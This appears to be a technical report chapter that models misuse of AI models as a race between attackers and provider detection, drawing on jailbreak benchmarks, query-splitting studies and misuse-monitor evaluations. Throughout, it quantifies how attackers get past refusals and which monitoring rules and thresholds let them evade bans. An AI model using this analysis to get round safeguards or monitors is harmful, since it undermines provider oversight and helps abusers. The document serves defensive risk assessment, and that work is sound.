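Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform, Lakana 360, monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile operators. It can identify speakers by voice, flag people who use encryption, and compile a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant. Claude did much of the engineering, but the finished system runs on the customer's own premises with local AI models. Anthropic banned the account and states that such bans "do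 not affect the deployed product". The ban did end Claude's help with design work, which may slow later upgrades.

When harm continues after a ban at time B, the total harm is H(B) + R(B), where R(B) is the harm done after the ban. Suppose a surveillance system takes 10 days to build and then runs for a year, with ban times as in the running example. Counting surveillance only until the ban gives an expected total of about one day per attempt, because 20 percent of builders finish and they keep their accounts for another 5 days on average. Counting the whole year gives 74 days. This is in effect threshold harm, with h equal to all the harm the system does over its lifetime.

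How much of that harm can be undone depends on the case. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reduces the severity of harm by the probability of detecting it in time multiplied by the probability of repairing it once detected. With probabilities of 80 and 50 percent, severity would fall by 40 percent. A bank may be able to reverse a fraudulent payment, but an AI company cannot remove software from a government's servers, so its probability of repair is close to zero. If a system takes 10 days to build, moving the ban from day 30 to day 12 would prevent some upgrades but leave the working system in place.

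## Modeling the attacker's progress

The running example assumes that the attacker needs ten days of work. Those days consist of requests to the AI model, many of which fail, and whatever the attacker does between them. A model that calculates the completion time from these parts can use jailbreak test results, which are measured in attempts rather than days.

### From requests to days

We start with k, the number of useful answers the attacker needs from the AI model. Attack trees are one way to count them. In the trees that Kordy and colleagues describe, some steps are all required, while others are alternatives and the attacker needs only one. Times and costs can therefore be calculated from the bottom of the tree up. Consecutive steps add up, and the attacker can take the quickest of any alternatives. The value of k is then the number of answers on the attacker's chosen route that must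 come from the AI model.

A model's answer to a harmful request can be useless even if it isn't a refusal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that sent the same harmful requests many times. The success rate was 100 percent when the test checked only for refusal phrases, but 50 percent when another AI model judged the content of the answers.

The other inputs are p, the chance that a request yields a useful answer, r, the number of requests per day, and W, the days of offline work between answers. Each useful answer takes 1/p requests on average, so the average completion time is

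E[C] = k/(pr) + W.

W excludes any offline work the attacker does after getting the last answer they need. That work delays the harm, but a ban cannot interrupt it, so the race ends when the attacker gets that answer.

Suppose an attacker needs 20 useful answers, has a 0.2 chance of getting one from each request, sends 10 requests a day and does no offline work. The job takes 100 requests, or 10 days, on average. If each request has a 0.02 chance of being detected, the detection hazard is about 0.2 per day, as in the running example.

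Each request then sets off an alarm with probability 0.02, yields a useful answer without an alarm with probability 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.196, and otherwise leaves the attacker where they were. The next useful answer therefore comes before an alarm with probability 0.196/(0.196 + 0.02) = 0.907. Doing this 20 times in a row has probability 0.143. For a detection chance d per request, the general formula is

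P(k useful answers before an alarm) = [p(1 − d)/(p(1 − d) + d)]ᵏ,

which has the same form as the formula for Kouam and Rass's step-by-step intruder.

With a universal jailbreak from the start, every request succeeds, so 20 requests are enough and the probability of finishing undetected rises to 0.98²⁰ = 0.668. That probability would be 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.364 if the attacker first had to use 30 requests on the same account to find the jailbreak.

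The next table adds the 2-day enforcement delay, and two of its rows also add half a day of offline work between consecutive useful answers.

| Attacker | Average time to the last answer | Finishes undetected | Finishes before a ban with a 2-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success chance 0.2 | 10 days | 0.143 | 0.215 |
| Success chance 0.2, with offline work | 19.5 days | 0.143 | About 0.18 |
| Universal jailbreak | 2 days | 0.668 | 1 |
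| Universal jailbreak, with offline work | 11.5 days | 0.668 | 0.724 |

The third row is the worst case for a provider, because the jailbreak shortens the whole job to the length of the delay. Offline work gives the provider back some of the lost time. It creates no traffic and so triggers no alarms, but once an alarm has gone off, the days spent offline still count toward the delay. The Yemeni cell, for example, had to test-fire its rocket before it could ask the next question.

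Testers are more likely to get the success chance, p, wrong than any other input. If half of the answers counted as successes here were useless, p would be 0.1 rather than 0.2, and the chance of finishing undetected would drop from 0.143 to 0.024. A test that counts every non-refusal as a success can therefore overstate the risk several times over.

### Some answers are much harder to get

In the example, every answer has the same chance of success per request. If ten of the answers instead have a chance of 0.35 and the other ten a chance of 0.05, the average is still 0.2, but the attacker needs 229 requests on average instead of 100. This is because each of the harder answers takes an average of 20 requests. The chance of collecting all 20 answers undetected falls to 0.019.

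This is consistent with the earlier result that variation in working time favors attackers, because that result applies when the average working time is fixed, and here the average more than doubles.

Jailbreak tests usually report coverage, the share of harmful questions for which at least one of n attempts succeeds. Let Θ be the success chance of a question drawn at random from the test. If attempts on the same question are independent, all n fail with probability (1 − Θ)ⁿ. As *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* sets out, coverage is then

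Cₙ = 1 − E[(1 − Θ)ⁿ].

Replacing Θ with its average q and calculating 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ generally overstates coverage. For a test where half the questions have a 0.35 chance of being solved per attempt and half have a 0.05 chance, this formula predicts 89 percent coverage after ten attempts, but the correct figure is 69 percent. By then nearly all the easy questions are solved, so further attempts on them add almost nothing, while about 60 percent of the hard ones remain unsolved. Because (1 − x)ⁿ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the formula never understates coverage, and that it overstates it whenever questions differ in success chance and n is at least 2.

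A given method may have no chance of success on some questions. Coverage then levels off at 1 − P(Θ = 0), however many attempts the attacker makes. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* constructs two cases with the same average success chance, 0.1, and the same correlation between attempts, but coverage eventually reaches 100 percent in one and stops at 53 percent in the other. No finite test can distinguish an impossible question from a very hard one.

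In a race against a ban, that distinction hardly matters. If each request has a 0.02 chance of being detected, an attacker sends an average of 50 requests by the time the alarm goes off. If each request also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the answer to a question, the attacker would get it before the alarm only about 5 percent of the time, so the question is close to impossible for this attacker.

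The average success rate is the right number to use in one situation, which Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The attacker aims each attempt at a new question drawn at random and is satisfied with any success, so the chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts depends only on the average. This might describe someone looking for any one of many interchangeable targets, but not someone who needs a specific set of instructions and so cannot skip the hard parts.

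### Thousands of attempts at the same question

Feng and colleagues wanted to use a test of only 100 attempts to predict how often an attacker succeeds within 1,000. They took 159 harmful questions from a standard benchmark and tested them in 12 settings, which combined three automated attack methods, two AI models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. In each setting they collected 10,000 attempts per question, which gave them the true success rates to check predictions from small samples against.

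Their model assumes that success chances across questions follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, coverage is then approximately

1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter α describes how many questions have success chances near zero. A small α means many such questions and slow progress late on.

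For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues estimated α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, which implies an average success chance of 0.147 per attempt. The fitted distribution gives 60 percent coverage after 20 attempts, whereas applying the average to every question would give 96 percent. From there, doubling the number of attempts reduces the number of unanswered questions by only about a quarter.

Across the 12 settings, predictions from 100 attempts missed the true success rate at 1,000 attempts by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which uses each question's own success rate in the small sample, missed by 12.04 points. It treats a question with no success in 100 attempts as impossible, so it understates the risk, whereas using the overall average overstates it. The beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of the 12 settings.

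In the same data, the attack with α = 0.37 starts out behind another method but overtakes it by the fifteenth attempt. A provider therefore should not rank attack methods by how well they do on the first attempt, because which method is more dangerous depends on how many attempts the provider's monitoring allows.

For any single question, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the average of this chance over many questions can shrink much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. After many attempts, a tail of very hard questions accounts for most of the average.

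*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the power is fixed. In tests of small open models with 400 harmful prompts and up to 10,000 attempts on each, the share of unbroken prompts fell faster and faster as attempts accumulated. Biroli proposes a distribution with fewer extremely hard prompts than the beta distribution. Fitted on 100 attempts, it predicted the unbroken share for more attempts to within a factor of about 1.2, whereas the beta distribution was off by a factor of 1.7 on one AI model and almost 2 on another. Most of these tests added noise to the AI model's internal representation of the prompt, which a commercial provider's customers cannot do. However, altering the text's characters instead gave a similar pattern.

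The dispute matters for an attacker who can make thousands of attempts. On one of Biroli's two models, the rival curves were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and at a 0.02 detection chance per request, only about one attacker in 400 gets that far without triggering an alarm. Biroli's check of the judges is more worrying for a race model. On the same answers, one automated judge flagged 4.4 percent as unsafe and another 0.3 percent. When humans examined samples, they agreed with 14 percent of the first judge's flags and 79 percent of the second's. The choice of judge can change p by a factor of ten or more, far more than the choice of curve does over the first 300 or so attempts.

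### The first success against an AI agent

Attackers try something else after a refusal, so their chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. Let hᵢ be the chance of success on attempt i, given that all earlier attempts have failed. Coverage after n attempts is then 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ), even if the attempts are not independent. In survival analysis, hᵢ is called a hazard rate, here with time measured in attempts instead of days.

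*Helpful to a Fault*, published in February 2026, estimates such hazards for AI agents that can use tools. The test covers 44 harmful behaviors, each worded four ways, for a total of 176 prompts. An AI attacker breaks each task into phases and pursues them in conversation, adjusting to the agent's replies. The attacker can try up to ten strategies per prompt, with up to ten turns each, and a strategy succeeds only if the agent completes every phase. Time is measured as the number of strategies tried. If all ten fail, the time is censored, meaning that the first success would come after the tenth strategy or never.

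With up to ten strategies, the attacker succeeded on 83 to 87 percent of prompts against Qwen3-Next and on 26 to 32 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on whether the prompt named the tools to use. A separate score measures how much of the harmful task the agent carried out. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 percent when the attacker simply asked, 28 percent after five strategies and 32 percent after ten, so the second five strategies added much less than the first five.

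*Helpful to a Fault* also estimates the factor by which an attack's language multiplies the hazard, comparing each behavior with the same behavior in English. Urdu raised the hazard by 18 to 108 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, while Telugu lowered it by 26 to 56 percent for Qwen3-Next, largely because the agent used its tools badly in Telugu. A race model could include these factors directly, but they evidently do not carry over from one AI model to another.

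*Helpful to a Fault* summarizes how early the successes come by adding up the share of prompts broken so far after each of the ten strategies. The score is 10 if every prompt breaks at the first strategy and 0 if none ever breaks. Like an average working time, this score can hide large differences in when the successes come. It is 5 if half the prompts break at the first strategy and the rest never do, but also if every prompt breaks at the sixth. An attacker whose account lasts for only three strategies would succeed half the time in the first case and never in the second.

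Counting requests instead of strategies shows how much detection would change these results. If each request carries a 2 percent risk of an alarm, a full strategy of ten requests carries an 18 percent risk. An attacker who needed all ten strategies at full length would have only a 13 percent chance of remaining undetected. The later part of the curve therefore matters little unless the attacker has several accounts.

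*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested newer models on 7,826 harmful requests. The most effective automated attack, which explores several rewordings in parallel, succeeded on 8.5 percent of requests against Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0 percent against Claude Fable 5 and 8.8 percent against Fable 5.1. Successes usually came in the first or second round of rewording, and further rounds added little.

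Unequal difficulty among requests would produce this pattern. The requests that can succeed do so early, leaving mostly hard ones, so the hazard falls even if the attacker is no worse at the tenth attempt than at the first. A constant p fitted to the early successes would greatly overestimate the attacker's later chance of success.

Difficulty also varies by subject. A single persuasive rewording worked on 7.6 percent of all requests to Fable 5.1 but on 45.6 percent of those about psychological manipulation. A provider estimating p for a particular threat needs to test that threat, preferably using the exact steps in the attack tree. Franco counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed that the answer was harmful. For one attack on Opus 4.8, this panel confirmed 15.5 percent of the successes marked by the attack's own scorer.

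These studies measure p and, at best, how it varies across questions. They do not measure k, because each stops at the first success on each question, while a harmful project may need many answers that build on one another. They also cannot show whether a wording that worked once will work for the attacker's next question, which is the difference between the first and third rows of the earlier table. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues addresses this with a curve showing the effort needed to evade safeguards as the number of requests increases.

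### Answers the attacker could get elsewhere

An attacker who gets 20 useful answers may gain nothing if those answers are already on the internet or available from an open model without safeguards on the attacker's own computer. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines uplift as the share of harmful tasks completed by attacking a strong, guarded model minus the share that a weak, unguarded model completes when asked directly.

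Many standard tests are too easy to show any uplift. Brown and colleagues found that most of the weak models they tried scored above 80 percent on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of a popular benchmark. To find harder questions, they generated 4,800 and kept those that capable models answered consistently, safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong. About 1 percent met all three conditions, including 50 multiple-choice questions in biology.

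A weak model did about as well as random guessing on these questions. GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best conventional jailbreak raised this to 18.7 percent. Splitting each question into harmless-looking parts and having the weak model combine the answers raised it to 50.6 percent.

Splitting a question into parts increases both k, the number of successes the attacker needs, and p, the chance that each attempt succeeds. GPT-5 answered 48 percent of the parts but only about 1 percent of the whole questions. If the attacker needs answers to all twelve parts, attempts are independent and each request has a 0.02 chance of being detected, the attacker gets the full answer before detection with probability 0.61, compared with 0.33 for repeating the whole question. Parts that look harmless may also be less likely to be detected,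 which would widen the gap.

Splitting a task does not always help the attacker. *Magnet* (2026) compares making a request in a single message, over several messages and across separate sessions. Refusals made up a smaller share of failures as the task was spread more widely, but for some AI models this did not meaningfully raise the success rate. Brown and colleagues also found that splitting made answers worse when the strong model would answer the whole question, so evasion somewhat lowers the quality of what the attacker gets.

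Help from an unguarded model reduces the number of answers that expose the attacker to detection. If it supplies 12 of the 20 answers in the example, only 8 must come from the guarded model, and the chance of finishing undetected rises from 0.143 to 0.460. But the unguarded model is weaker and probably supplies the easy parts. If the remaining 8 answers have a success chance of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the chance of finishing undetected is 0.226.

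The guarded model's uplift also depends on what the attacker could do without it. Suppose an attacker has a 30 percent chance of reaching the goal by other means, whether after a ban or without ever using the guarded model. With a completion probability of 0.143, the uplift is 0.143 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.10. The uplift is larger if the answers obtained before the ban make it easier to finish elsewhere. If an open model could supply everything the attacker needs, the uplift is zero, and even a perfect ban would not lower the attacker's chance of success.

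The result therefore depends heavily on which unguarded model the attacker can run. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, which fits on an ordinary gaming computer, as their main weak model. To confirm that the biology questions were answerable, they checked that three capable models agreed on the answers. Two of those three, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, are also open models. An attacker with the hardware to run them would gain little on these 50 questions from attacking GPT-5.

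## Modeling the time until detection

The running example assumes a detection hazard of 0.2 per day. In practice, a monitor checks requests or whole sessions and flags the ones that look harmful, and a rule sets how many flags on one account trigger an alarm. The detection time is how long the attacker takes to accumulate that many flags. In their work on covert misuse, Brown and colleagues count a defense as successful only if it flags the attacker before the harmful task is complete. This is also the condition for the provider to win a race with no enforcement delay.

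### Exposure in requests or in days

If flags depend on what the attacker sends, the natural unit of exposure is the request. A daily hazard suits checks that run on a schedule, such as a nightly scan of new accounts. A 0.02 chance of an alarm per request matches a hazard of 0.2 per day only at 10 requests a day. For a job of 100 requests, the two compare as follows:

| Requests per day | Days to finish | Undetected, 0.02 chance per request | Undetected, hazard of 0.2 per day |
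|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.133 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.133 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.133 | 0.00005 |

If the true risk of detection is per request, a provider that applies one daily rate to everyone will overestimate the fast attacker's chance of staying undetected by a factor of five and estimate the slow attacker's chance at close to zero.

As before, a fixed enforcement delay favors fast attackers. With a 2-day delay and a 0.02 chance of detection per request, the attacker who sends 50 requests a day always finishes before the ban. The other two finish with probability 0.199 and 0.144. A cap on daily requests therefore does little to help the monitor catch a given attacker, but it reduces how much of the job the attacker can finish during the delay.

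Published tests usually measure time to detection in requests or turns. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, count the attacker turns before the monitor flags a harmful one. If the monitor misses an attack completely, they record the attack's full length. This keeps misses in the average, but it makes an undetected ten-turn attack look the same as one caught after ten turns. For a race model, modelers should record misses separately as censored times, and they have to find out how many turns a real attacker takes per day to convert turns into time.

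### How many flags make an alarm

Suppose the attacker needs n = 100 harmful requests, and the monitor flags each one with probability d = 0.05, independently of the others. If the provider acts after k flags, the attacker escapes with probability

P(fewer than k flags) = Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ⁻¹ C(n, j) dʲ(1 − d)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j requests out of n. The table also shows the result with a 2-day delay for an attacker who sends 10 requests a day, so that only flags on the first 80 requests come in time. The last column is for honest users who send 1,000 requests, each with a 0.001 chance of a false flag.

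| Flags needed | Attacker escapes, no delay | Attacker finishes before the ban, 2-day delay | Honest users who reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.118 | 0.231 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.436 | 0.629 | 0.4% |

Acting on a single flag catches nearly every attacker but also most honest users, each of whom takes up a reviewer's time. Waiting for five flags spares the honest users but lets most attackers finish.

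The k-th flag comes after k/d requests on average, which is 20 for the first flag and 60 for the third. Under a three-flag rule, the hazard is zero at the start and rises as flags accumulate, so the rule is especially weak against short jobs. An attacker with a universal jailbreak who needs only 20 requests escapes a one-flag rule with probability 0.358 and a three-flag rule with probability 0.925.

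Providers use both kinds of rule. According to its *Safety checks*, OpenAI blocks a user's identifier after a single high-confidence violation and can revoke a whole organization's access after repeated violations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes investigating patterns of violations before acting against an account.

A one-flag rule with a stricter monitor may do as well as a three-flag rule. The provider would have to cut false flags by about 92 percent to bring the share of honest users who trigger the one-flag rule down to 8 percent. The one-flag rule would then match the three-flag rule's escape probability of 0.118 if the monitor still flagged 2.1 percent of harmful requests. The stricter monitor is therefore the better choice if it makes this cut while losing less than about 58 percent of its true flags. Whether any monitor can do this would have to be tested.

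The table's figures for honest users are also sensitive to the false-flag rate. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a jailbreak detector's threshold to flag 5 percent of a curated set of harmless prompts. On prompts from real users, it flagged between 12 and 27 percent, depending on the AI model. If the actual false-flag rate were three times the rate in the table, 58 percent of honest users would reach three flags, up from 8 percent.

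### Adding up evidence without counting flags

Counting flags discards information, because a request that just misses the cutoff counts for nothing. *SafeDream* (2026), a system for detecting jailbreaks that unfold over several turns, adds up weak evidence with a method from 1954 called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each turn gets a risk score r between 0 and 1, which the system converts to log-odds, Λ = ln(r/(1 − r)). The running total is

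Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ),

where κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. The alarm goes off when G reaches a set level, A. If κ is −4, which corresponds to a risk score of about 0.02, and A is 10, then ten turns in a row with a score of only 0.05 are enough, since each adds 1.06.

This baseline would cause false alarms if it were used on whole accounts over months. When κ equals the average for honest users, their totals don't tend to fall, and chance alone pushes them up over time. If the log-odds vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, an honest user's total averages about 25 after 1,000 requests, far above the alarm level of 10. The provider would have to set κ somewhat higher, and would then miss the weakest attacks.

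*Magnet* instead counts the attack components a user obtains across all sessions. Experts list in advance the components that each kind of attack requires, such as a form that captures passwords or code that sends email. The detector flags a user who has obtained a set fraction of the components for any one attack. Repeated components and harmless activity don't add to the count.

Detection then depends on the attacker's progress. Suppose the attacker needs 20 useful answers, sends 10 requests a day and has a 0.2 chance of success with each. If the alarm comes at the tenth useful answer, the attacker must get ten more from the 20 requests that fit into a 2-day delay, which happens with probability 0.003. With a universal jailbreak, ten more answers take one day, so the attacker always wins. Both results assume that the detector recognizes every component.

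### Why flags on one attacker are correlated

The escape probability of 0.006 is 0.95 to the power of 100, which is correct only if the flags are independent. Flags on a single attacker's requests rarely are. An attacker tends to stick to one topic, one language and whatever disguise worked last time, so a monitor that misses the first request will probably miss the second for the same reason. When Brown, Bhargav and colleagues had people attack their monitor for two months, the attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak even after switching accounts.

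Lohn treats a similar problem for layers of defense. If each of n defenses fails with probability p, all of them fail with probability pⁿ when failures are independent, and with probability fⁿ⁻¹pⁿ when each failure makes the next one f times as likely. Applying the same formulas to 100 requests that each escape detection with probability p = 0.95, a factor of f = 1.02 raises the probability that all of them escape from 0.006 to 0.042.

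Even that dependence is mild, because every request after the first still has a 3.1 percent chance of being flagged. Persistent differences between attackers matter more. Suppose the monitor flags 9 percent of requests from half of all attackers and 1 percent from the other half. The average is still 5 percent, but the share of attackers who get through 100 requests without a flag rises from 0.6 percent to 18 percent. Under a three-flag rule, the share who avoid a ban rises from 12 percent to 46 percent. In both cases, nearly all of them are from the group flagged at 1 percent.

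In such a mixed population, the observed hazard of detection falls over time even though each attacker's own risk stays the same, just as the hazard of a first jailbreak falls once the easy requests are used up. The hazard of detection is 5 percent at the first request. After 20 requests, the monitor has caught most of the conspicuous attackers, and the hazard among the rest is 2.3 percent, falling to 1.1 percent after 50 requests. Fitting a constant hazard to the first few days would badly underestimate how many attackers last for weeks.

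Accumulating evidence, by contrast, tends to raise the hazard. In tests by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, the flag rate rose early in a conversation and then leveled off, but it kept rising as related activity built up across sessions. The hazard for the whole population can therefore rise at first and fall later.

A real monitor's detection rates for different attackers can be much further apart than 9 percent and 1 percent. Tehabsim and colleagues tested one detector on the AI model Llama-3 against twelve families of jailbreak, with the threshold set to falsely flag 5 percent of real users' prompts. The detector caught 95.6 percent of prompts from one family and 0.2 percent from another, with an average of 74 percent. If every request had a 74 percent chance of being flagged, almost nobody would get through even ten requests. But if attackers were spread evenly over the twelve families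 and each stayed with one, about 7 percent would get through 100 requests, almost all of them using the family with the 0.2 percent detection rate. These were published attacks on a small, older model, and the attackers didn't try to evade the detector. A 5 percent false-flag rate is also too high for bans, since an honest user would be flagged about 50 times in 1,000 requests. At a 1 percent false-flag rate, the average detection rate dropped to 17 percent.

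Honest users' flags are correlated too. Suppose 1 percent of honest users work in, say, computer security, one in ten of their requests is falsely flagged, and no one else is ever flagged. The average false-flag rate is still 0.001, but only 1 percent of honest users reach three flags instead of 8 percent. Each of those users collects about 100 flags in 1,000 requests, so raising the limit from three to five does not help them.

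### Attackers whom the monitor never flags

In the extreme case, some attackers have no chance of being flagged. They may split their work into pieces that all look harmless, or pursue an attack that is missing from the monitor's list of components. If u is this undetectable fraction and S₀(t) is the survival function for everyone else, then the probability that an attacker is still undetected at time t is

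S(t) = u + (1 − u)S₀(t).

Only the second term shrinks to zero as time passes. If u is 10 percent, the completion probability among attackers who persist until they finish cannot fall below 10 percent, no matter how fast the provider detects and bans the others.

For the running example, an undetectable fraction of 10 percent raises the completion probability from 0.202 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.202 = 0.282. Doubling the detection rate to 0.4 per day then cuts the probability by about half, to 0.137, whereas without undetectable attackers it would cut it by four fifths, to 0.041. To stop 95 percent of attempts, a provider has to detect some of the attackers it currently cannot, because faster detection alone cannot bring the completion probability below 0.1.

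The effect on steady harm is even larger. If an undetected fraud operation runs for a year, the average harm per attacker rises from 7 days' worth to about 43. Yet the attackers the provider catches still trigger an alarm after 5 days on average, so its ban records look as good as before.

"Undetectable" means undetectable by a particular monitor. A victim's complaint or a police tip may still expose the attacker, and some attackers give up for their own reasons. If only half of the undetectable attackers would persist long enough to finish, the floor is 5 percent of all attackers. An attacker can also be effectively undetectable when the chance of a flag is small but not zero. With a one-in-10,000 chance per request, an attacker gets through 100 requests unflagged 99 percent of the time.

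### A monitor inside the model

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports results that are unusually close to what a race model needs. Many monitors use a second language model to read the conversation, which is slow and expensive. The team, from Reflection AI, instead built a small classifier that reads activations, the internal numbers that the company's Beam model already computes as it processes text. The classifier updates a harm score at every token (a word or part of a word), so it can flag misuse partway through an answer.

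The training data consisted of about 52,000 conversations, most of them involving agents that use tools. An automated judge divided each conversation into chunks and labeled over a million of these as harmful or harmless. The thresholds were set so that the monitor would flag at most 5 percent of harmless conversations in a separate validation set. On new conversations, the monitor flagged 93.1 percent of harmful chunks and 5.4 percent of harmless conversations. A large language model reading the text flagged 72.7 percent of the harmful chunks.

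At the same setting, the monitor flagged only 0.56 percent of 3,217 benign coding sessions from real users. This rate is much lower than 5 percent because the validation conversations were deliberately difficult. But a programmer who opens 200 sessions a year would have a 67 percent chance of at least one false flag if sessions were independent. Such a flag can justify stopping an answer or looking more closely, but it would be a poor basis for an automatic ban.

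Alfano and colleagues tested the monitor against jailbreaks using recorded attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade had made 15,507 attempts at 88 harmful goals, and 1,282 of the attempts (8.27 percent) had succeeded. When the team replayed the successful attacks, the monitor flagged 1,195 of them by the end of the turn in which the attack succeeded. The remaining 87 are 0.56 percent of all attempts, which is the same as the figure for coding sessions by coincidence.

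The share of attempts that succeed while still unflagged is a completion probability: the chance that an attacker seeking a single answer gets it before the alarm, assuming no enforcement delay. Overall accuracy ignores when the flag comes. On the main test set, the monitor flagged 94 percent of the 2,828 harmful conversations at some point. The first flag came during or before the first harmful chunk in 1,865 of them, later in 795, and never in 168. So 28 percent of harmful conversations count as detected even though some harmful content had already passed through. Whether those flags came in time depends on how much more the attacker needed.

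Choosing a monitor by how well it classifies whole conversations can favor one that is worse at finding the harmful requests within them. Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical monitors on either a label for each chunk of a conversation or one label for the whole conversation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the monitor trained on whole-conversation labels was slightly better at recognizing harmful conversations, scoring 0.958 against 0.947 in one comparison, but it scored 0.641 against 0.900 at picking out the harmful requests.

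Pramod and colleagues found a similar gap between accuracy and timing, but it matters less in a race than their results suggest. Their monitors separated harmful from harmless conversations very well. On tasks split into harmless-looking parts, however, the monitors that judge the agent's actions raised their first flag between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal in only 33 to 50 percent of harmful conversations. Most of the mistimed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues reasonably give early flags no credit, because they interrupt the agent before it has done anything wrong. In a race against an actual attacker, an early flag gives the provider more time, although reviewers have less evidence to go on and the same sensitivity may catch more honest users.

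The drop in the success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 percent depends on the monitor stopping the answer. The monitor flagged 1,171 of the successful attacks before the answer began and another 24 during it. If only the earlier flags count, the remaining success rate is 0.72 percent. If a flag only starts a 2-day review, it prevents none of these successes, because the attacker already has the answer.

The remaining success rate per attempt is also not enough to describe the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 goals before monitoring, and 16 still had at least one unflagged success afterward. The number of successes fell by 93 percent, but the number of achievable goals fell by only 79 percent. On the other hand, Shade needed about 12 attempts per success, and the replay does not include the failures. If each of 11 failed attempts had even a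 20 percent chance of being flagged, independently, only 9 percent of attackers would reach their first success without a flag. Shade also received no feedback from the monitor, so it could not learn which attacks went unnoticed.

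## Response time and reviewer capacity between alarm and ban

In the running example, an alarm after day 8 comes too late to stop the attacker, however accurate the detector is. This deadline depends on the enforcement delay, which depends on the number of reviewers and how many alarms they get. EASI, the method for nuclear sites, shows the effect of a slow response, and Kaplan's work on counterterrorism covers what happens when responders are busy.

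### Alarms that come too late

EASI, short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, treats an attack on a nuclear site as a series of tasks, such as getting through a fence or forcing a door. Some tasks begin with a sensor. The probability of an alarm at sensor i, P(Aᵢ), is the chance that the sensor detects the intruder multiplied by the chance that the message reaches the guards. The guards then have to arrive before the intruder completes the remaining tasks, which happens with probability P(Rᵢ). The probability of interruption is

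P(I) = Σᵢ P(Rᵢ) × P(Aᵢ) × ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − P(Aⱼ)).

The product at the end is the chance that no earlier sensor raised the alarm, so each attack counts once, at its first alarm.

Sasser's 1978 guide gives an example in which a saboteur needs 10.6 minutes to complete seven tasks. The saboteur gets through the perimeter fence (2 minutes), crosses open ground to a point that a camera covers (1), crosses the rest (1), forces the locked exterior door (3), walks down a hallway (0.5), forces a locked interior door (3) and reaches the target (0.1). The camera has a 30 percent chance of detecting the saboteur, and each door's sensor has a 97 percent chance. A message gets through to the guards 90 percent of the time, and they take 4 minutes on average to arrive.

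| Sensor | Chance of an alarm | Time the saboteur still needs | Chance that guards arrive in time | Contribution to P(I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.27 | 7.6 minutes | Nearly 1 | 0.270 |
| Exterior door | 0.873 | 3.6 minutes | 0.128 | 0.082 |
| Interior door | 0.873 | 0.1 minutes | 0 | 0 |

The total probability of stopping the saboteur is 0.352, so the saboteur succeeds about two times in three, even though at least one sensor alerts the guards in 98.8 percent of attempts. The detection rate alone would therefore greatly overstate the site's security.

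The figure of 0.128 for the exterior door comes from comparing two uncertain times. On average the guards arrive 0.4 minutes too late, but both their response and the saboteur's remaining tasks vary, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.355 minutes. EASI assumes that this difference follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and approximates the chance that it is positive by

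exp(1.7μ/σ) / (1 + exp(1.7μ/σ)),

which was simple enough for the programmable pocket calculators of the time.

The sensor on the interior door is as good as the one on the exterior door, but it goes off only six seconds before the intruder finishes, so replacing it with a perfect sensor would change nothing. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of Sandia training slides, defines the critical detection point as the last detection point on the intruder's path at which the response still takes less time than the intruder needs to finish. With a 4-minute response, that point is the camera, the weakest sensor on the site.

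If the guards took 3 minutes instead of 4, the critical detection point would move to the exterior door. An alarm from the door's sensor, which has a 97 percent chance of detecting an intruder, would then leave them enough time to respond, and the probability of interruption would rise to about 0.88. Improving the camera's detection probability from 0.3 to 0.8 instead would raise the probability of interruption only to 0.751, and the camera's would have to exceed 0.86 to bring it above 0.8. Sasser also considers a barrier that closes off the hallway when the exterior door's alarm goes off. If the barrier lengthens the half-minute walk to between 2 and 2.5 minutes, the probability of interruption approaches 0.9.

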